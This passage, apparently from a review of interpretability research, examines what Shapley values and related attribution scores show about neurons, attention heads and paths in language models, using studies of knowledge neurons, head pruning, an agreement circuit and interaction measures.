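Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". A model could store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada, and one might still call each link a stored fact. The grammar experiments show that the scoring method can pick out a small group of neurons for a pattern that involves no facts, so being selected by the method is not evidence that a neuron stores a fact. The neurons Dai and colleagues found could still have something to do with facts.

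### Does the neuron belong to the fact?

If a neuron stores a fact, it should matter however someone asks about that fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2 and two Llama models. For each fact, they found the top neurons for several phrasings and measured how many appeared for more than one. With a fixed cut-off, three scoring methods all classed 42% of the facts in GPT-2 and 77% of those in Llama 3 8B as inconsistent.

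Deleting the neurons for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact had little effect on the other phrasings. In Llama 3 8B, the score for how well the deletion carried over was 0.04, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Deleting the neurons for all the phrasings carried over better, but it roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, so it damaged much more than the model's knowledge of the fact.

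Chen and colleagues propose amending the theory instead of abandoning it. They argue that the neurons for most facts correspond to particular questions, and that attention selects the right neurons for each question. In support, they found that weakening the strongest attention connections lowered the activation of the selected neurons much more than that of others. But we would also expect the neurons to depend on a question's wording if Niu and colleagues were right. Both groups reject the original claim that a few fixed neurons hold each fact, at least for most of the facts tested.

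*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) summarises another team's results on memorised text. Integrated gradients was among the better methods for finding neurons involved in a memorised passage. However, removing those neurons tended to disturb other memorised passages too, so they were not exclusive to one passage.

In GPT-2 small, which neurons scored highly depended little on the fact being tested. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the scoring method to the model's last MLP layer with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. If those neurons stored the fact, the probability should have fallen.

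The rise is compatible with positive scores because the scores describe ablating one neuron at a time, and the neurons may interact. Balogh found that the neurons push the model towards common function words, such as "the" and "in", and concluded that they direct the processing of information that arrives through attention. The experiment is strong evidence that these neurons don't store facts, but it covers one layer of one small model and doesn't show what the neurons in BERT do.

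Balogh's replacement label, "routing", needs separate evidence. One neuron's activity reliably indicates when the layer is in what Balogh calls its exception mode, but setting that neuron to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh therefore describes the neuron as an indicator of the routing, not its cause.

### A neuron for Barack Obama

A single neuron may still have a specific role despite these failures. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that represent a particular person, place or other entity. For each of 200 well-known entities, they chose the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts about different aspects of it, rather than starting from an importance score. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

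They then reversed the sign of each neuron's activation and increased its size. For the Obama neuron, this reduced a measure of the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the figure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, the intervention clearly reduced recall about the neuron's own entity without destabilising the model. This intervention is harsher than ablation because it drives the neuron to an abnormal value, so the results don't establish that the model would fail if the neuron were merely silent.

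A second experiment tested the proposed role more directly. Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave X an average entity representation, and set the chosen neuron to the value it has when the name is present. They used only neurons that had passed the first test and 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. A correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of the questions. The rate was only 1.8% when they activated a neuron chosen for a different entity, and also when they used the average representation alone.

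The same neuron usually responded to different spellings of Obama's name, and Yona and colleagues found similar stability for abbreviations such as "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages. These results support the claim that the neuron signals to later layers who the question is about. They don't suggest that it contains Obama's birthplace or his wife's name, which the model still has to retrieve. The 63.3% may be somewhat optimistic, because they chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity. The effects were also weaker in the other six models they tested.

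## What a high score supports, and what a mechanism claim needs besides

A ranking of components can be useful even if nobody knows what the components compute. Shapley values can help researchers choose candidates for closer study and predict the damage from removing several components at once. In the Space Invaders network, they also helped identify a harmful connection that had looked unimportant when it was removed alone. Pruning, the permanent removal of components, tests a ranking directly, because the components a model can work without should rank lowest.

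### Pruning a multilingual model

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 attention heads, on English examples of a task and tested it in other languages. They suspected that heads suited to one language add noise in others. In the first task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 15 languages, Held and Yang estimated the heads' Shapley values from accuracy on 512 examples. They then removed every head whose value had a confidence interval entirely below zero.

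This removed four to nine heads per language and raised accuracy on separate test data by an average of 1.59 percentage points, without retraining. Removing the same number of heads at random usually lowered accuracy. Removing heads by a gradient-based ranking, which measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each head, mostly preserved accuracy but improved it less. That ranking uses only the size of the gradient, so it can't distinguish a harmful head from a helpful one.

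In the second task, labelling parts of speech, accuracy improved in six of 13 languages, and the other seven had no heads to remove. Removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%, but removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so part of the gain did not depend on the ranking.

Held and Yang also returned to the first task and removed heads one after another, starting from the bottom of each ranking. The table gives the accuracy advantage of their Shapley ranking in percentage points.

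| Compared with | Average over all pruning levels | With 44% of capacity left |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5.8 | 20.9 |
| Shapley values from plain sampling | 1.6 | 15.1 |
| Gradient-based ranking | 0.6 | 12.2 |

The gradient-based ranking did better once more than 80% of the heads had been removed, although by then neither ranking left a model that performed much better than chance. The Shapley ranking may have done worse because Held and Yang stopped each sampling pass when fewer than half of the heads remained, so its scores contain no information about heavily pruned networks. It also took about 98 times as much computation. Someone who only wants a smaller model may reasonably prefer the gradient-based ranking, but the sign of the Shapley value helps identify heads that harm performance.

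The scores were less helpful for working out what a head does. The fifth head in layer six had a positive score for Swahili and a negative one for the other 14 languages, so Held and Yang infer that its function is specific to Swahili. In one example they show, it links the endings of two Swahili verb forms. But they also counted the inputs in which every token attended mainly to separator tokens, a possible sign that a head's function doesn't apply to the input. This happened in 56% of Swahili inputs and an average of 41% of inputs in the other languages.

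Held and Yang suggest that the head captures an infrequent Swahili pattern and adds noise elsewhere. The head might instead have no special role in Swahili and interfere less there because it is inactive more often. Removing the heads with negative English scores, including this one, lowered Swahili accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so the benefit to explain is small.

A ranking's usefulness also depends on its metric. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026), models write out their reasoning before answering maths problems. Mishra scored each head by how much mean-ablating it raised the loss on either the final answer or the reasoning. Because the reasoning usually states the answer already, the loss on the final answer was close to zero and gave almost no signal for ranking the heads.

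Mishra then pruned 12% to 13% of the heads in two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Ranking the heads by the answer instead of the reasoning made accuracy 27.6 points lower in one model and 32.2 points lower in the other. The results for two larger models were inconclusive. The head rankings come from single ablations, but a researcher computing Shapley values also has to choose between these metrics.

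### From a candidate to a mechanism claim

To turn a high-scoring component into part of a mechanism claim, a researcher needs to do four further things:

1. State which operation the component performs, on what inputs, and which later components use the result.
2. Derive a prediction that would fail if the component had another plausible role.
3. Test the prediction along the paths that supposedly carry the information.
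4. Repeat the test on inputs that played no part in finding the component.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did much of this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a language model with 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The guard near the doctors", the model should prefer "is" to "are" because the verb agrees with "guard". Their metric, the agreement gap, is the log probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and it averaged 3.48 on the 192 pairs of test sentences.

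Yao and colleagues began with the steps any solution needs. The model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry this information to the last position, and favour the matching verb. To find candidate neurons for these steps, they used a gradient method called relevance patching, which multiplies each neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the agreement gap. This product is not a Shapley value, but it plays the same role in the argument. They called the method a "hypothesis generator" and tested the candidates by intervention.

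They used two interventions, mean ablation and an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention gave a component the activation it has when the subject has the opposite number, as in "The guards near the doctors". If the component carries all the information about the subject's number, the gap should move from +3.48 to −3.48. A component that supplies a constant would leave the gap unchanged.

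Ablating head 7 in layer 13 removed 67% of the gap, and swapping its output moved the gap 68% of the way to full reversal. None of the other 127 heads exceeded about 14% on both measures. Yao and colleagues then assembled 21 candidate neurons, mostly from the ranking, and dropped three whose removal made little difference. The final circuit has ten neurons at the subject, head 7 in layer 13, and eight neurons at the last position.

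Ablating the whole circuit removed 78% of the gap, and swapping it moved the gap 83% of the way to reversal. Doing the same to the head and all the MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions gave 83% and 88%, although that set has about 6,000 times as many neurons. When Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of all those other neurons with activations from sentences whose subjects had the opposite grammatical number, the gap stayed at about 3.5.

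### Ruling out other roles

A neuron that is active on the subject "guards" might detect nouns in general or only plural nouns. A general noun detector would also be active on "guard". Yao and colleagues measured the ten neurons on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 other words. One neuron averaged 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words, and the other nine showed the same pattern. The neurons therefore signal plurals, and the singular is the default when they are inactive.

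They might instead respond to the ending "-s", which all the plural subjects in Yao and colleagues' swaps share. Irregular plurals such as "children" and singular nouns such as "boss" would help separate the two roles.

Of the eight neurons at the last position, three favour the right verb form and five oppose it. Ablating the five together increased the agreement gap by 24.7%. A researcher who removed every component with a negative score would probably discard them. The model might do better without them, but a description of its mechanism should include them.

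To test whether a neuron at the subject acts through a particular head, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's activation and measured the change in the gap. They then repeated the swap while holding the signal that the head passed on from the subject at its original value. The part of the effect that disappeared had gone through that head. They found that many of the relevant neurons first worked through a head in layer 15 and switched to the layer 13 head during training, long after the model had learned agreement.

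They also used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output. Swapping that direction had about the same effect as swapping the whole output, while swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. One direction would probably not be enough if later layers had to compute the noun's number from a full description of the noun.

### Fresh inputs

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences with a phrase such as "near the doctors" between the subject and verb. They then swapped the same components in other sentences.

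| Test sentences | How far the swap moved the gap towards reversal |
|---|---|
| Same structure and vocabulary | 83% |
| New subjects | 82% |
| New verbs | 85% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 80% |
| "The guard", with the verb next | 78% |
| 80 sentences adapted from WikiText | 82% |
| "The guard near the doctors often" | 42% |

The failure in the last row narrows the claim, because the swap no longer reversed the model's average preference when an adverb came before the verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the final neurons may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase, and propose searching for other neurons that take over after an adverb. Averaging a Shapley value over all the sentence types could have hidden this failure.

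The account is incomplete in other ways. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. Yao and colleagues left the first MLP layer out of the circuit because ablating it at the subject broadly damaged the model's predictions. They suggest it may construct the information about number that the circuit then transports. This layer might well have had the highest Shapley value, even though its role in agreement is the least certain part of the account.

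In the main tests, the two sentences in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The tests therefore show how information about the subject reaches the verb, but not how the model selects "guard" over "doctors". To study that step, a researcher could swap the signals that determine where the layer 13 head attends.

### Dividing the credit within a head

One might hope to learn a head's role from the way *Circuit Fingerprints* divides its importance among its query, key and value. Let v(C) measure how strongly the head's output points towards the right answer when the channels in C carry signals from the original prompt and the rest carry signals from the contrasting one. The query's Shapley value is then

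φ(Q) = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)]

The calculation is exact because there are only eight coalitions. In GPT-2 small, the query received most of the credit in the name mover heads, while the key received most in the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues had already established what these heads do, so this result shows that the split of credit can differ between known roles, but not that a researcher could identify an unknown role from it.

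The choice of contrasting prompt can also determine how credit is divided among a head's query, keys and values. Suppose the two prompts are identical until the second mention of a name. GPT-2's tokens can't receive information from later ones, so the keys and values at the first two names are the same in both prompts. If a head attends only to those names, its query must then get all the credit. If the contrasting prompt instead used different names from the start, the keys and values could get credit too.

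The split also doesn't show which operation a head performs. A head that copies a name and a head that writes the name's position could both depend mainly on their queries. Swapping the positions while keeping the names fixed would distinguish them.

### Following the paths

A component can affect the output through several paths whose effects cancel. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) therefore score whole paths from input to output. For each path, they multiply the derivatives that describe how each neuron affects the next, then add up these products as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. The scores of all paths sum to the total change in the output.

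Their toy network has inputs a and b, a hidden neuron c = a × b, and output d = a + b − c. Each input reaches d directly and through c. In this example, both inputs are 2 and the baseline is 0, so d = 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The table gives each path's effect, which is the output with that path intact minus the output with it ablated.

| Path | Effect with all other paths intact | Effect with all other paths ablated | Shapley value |
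|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a → c → d | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| b → c → d | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | −4 | 4 | 0 |

Inputs a and b each score 2 − 2 = 0 overall. A researcher who saw only these totals might conclude that neither input matters, although each acts strongly through two opposing paths. Liu and colleagues found similar cancellation in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One hidden neuron was active on images of 3 but contributed little to the score for 3, because the effects of its 16,384 paths to the outputs largely cancelled.

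Reporting a path's effect in every combination of the other paths is more informative than reporting only the mean. In the toy network, the direct path from a always contributes 2. a's path through c contributes −4 if b's path through c is intact and 0 otherwise, so it never contributes its Shapley value of −2. This variation shows that the paths through c interact.

Liu and colleagues' own score equals the Shapley value in this network but not in general. They treat their score as one summary of the distribution, with the advantage that it takes much less computation.

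Even the full distribution for this input is not enough to identify what c computes. If c were twice the smaller of a and b, it would also be 4 when both inputs are 2 and 0 when either is 0, so every path would have the same effect in every combination. But if both inputs were 1, the original network would output 1 and the altered one would output 0. Testing a new input can therefore reveal a difference that no ablation on the old input could.

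### Reporting interactions

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris recommend measuring interactions separately. For two components, the interaction is the pair's Harsanyi dividend, v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). If v is 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 otherwise, the interaction is −1 when either component alone can produce the behaviour and +1 when both are needed. To check a larger group with little compute, they suggest comparing the effect of ablating the whole group with the sum of the effects of ablating its members individually. A difference shows that some members interact, but not which ones. If there is no difference, the interactions may be absent or may cancel.

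Mishra made this comparison for 50 groups of 100 neurons in one of the reasoning models. Ablating a whole group raised the loss in 90% of cases, but the single-neuron effects summed to a negative number in all 50 groups. Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel. However, the typical single-neuron effect was smaller than the change caused by a disturbance the size of a rounding error, so numerical error may explain part of the disagreement. Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, which is a practical reason not to assign roles to neurons based on tiny individual scores.

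Pairwise interaction scores can also mislead. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses as its basic example a function of three random bits that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two bits doesn't help predict the output. Some interaction indices therefore give every pair a score of zero and miss the three-way interaction. Others spread it over the pairs, giving each a score of magnitude 1/4, which wrongly suggests that two bits interact without the third.

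Aghilar and colleagues replace the single score with three numbers per component, based on its smallest contribution, its largest contribution and its contribution when it is restored alone:

- unique part = smallest contribution
- redundant part = contribution alone − smallest contribution
- synergistic part = largest contribution − contribution alone

They calculated these for ten heads in GPT-2 small, using all 1,024 coalitions, and could distinguish backup heads from heads that work together. But this summary also discards information. In the network that needs C and at least one of A and B, A and C each contribute 0 alone, 0 at worst and 1 at best, although C is necessary and A is not. Their ordinary Shapley values, 1/6 for A and 2/3 for C, are more informative here.

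### Taking the smallest contribution

In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) score each feature by its smallest contribution alone. In the causal chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, the three features have Shapley values of 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6 but MinShap scores of 0, 0 and 1.

The method assumes that a component that adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one. For neural networks, this assumption needs a separate justification. Zheng and Raskutti suppose that circuits consist of modules that behave roughly independently under ablation. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail if there is strong redundancy, if modules interact non-linearly, or if the network reorganises when parts are missing.

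Simple redundancy does not violate the assumption. If A and B are exact backups for each other, A adds nothing once B is intact, and restoring more components doesn't change that. But the smallest contribution of each is zero, so a researcher who discarded every such component would remove both and lose the behaviour.

Steps that depend on one another are a bigger problem, as the game of A, B and C showed. In the agreement circuit, the layer 13 head has little information to transmit until the neurons that detect plurals are restored. Its smallest contribution may therefore be close to zero, even though ablating it in the intact model removes two thirds of the agreement gap. The five neurons that oppose the right verb are also a problem, because Zheng and Raskutti's proof requires that no contribution is negative. The modular assumption is therefore least reliable for circuits in which one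 component uses another's output, and most mechanism claims describe such circuits.
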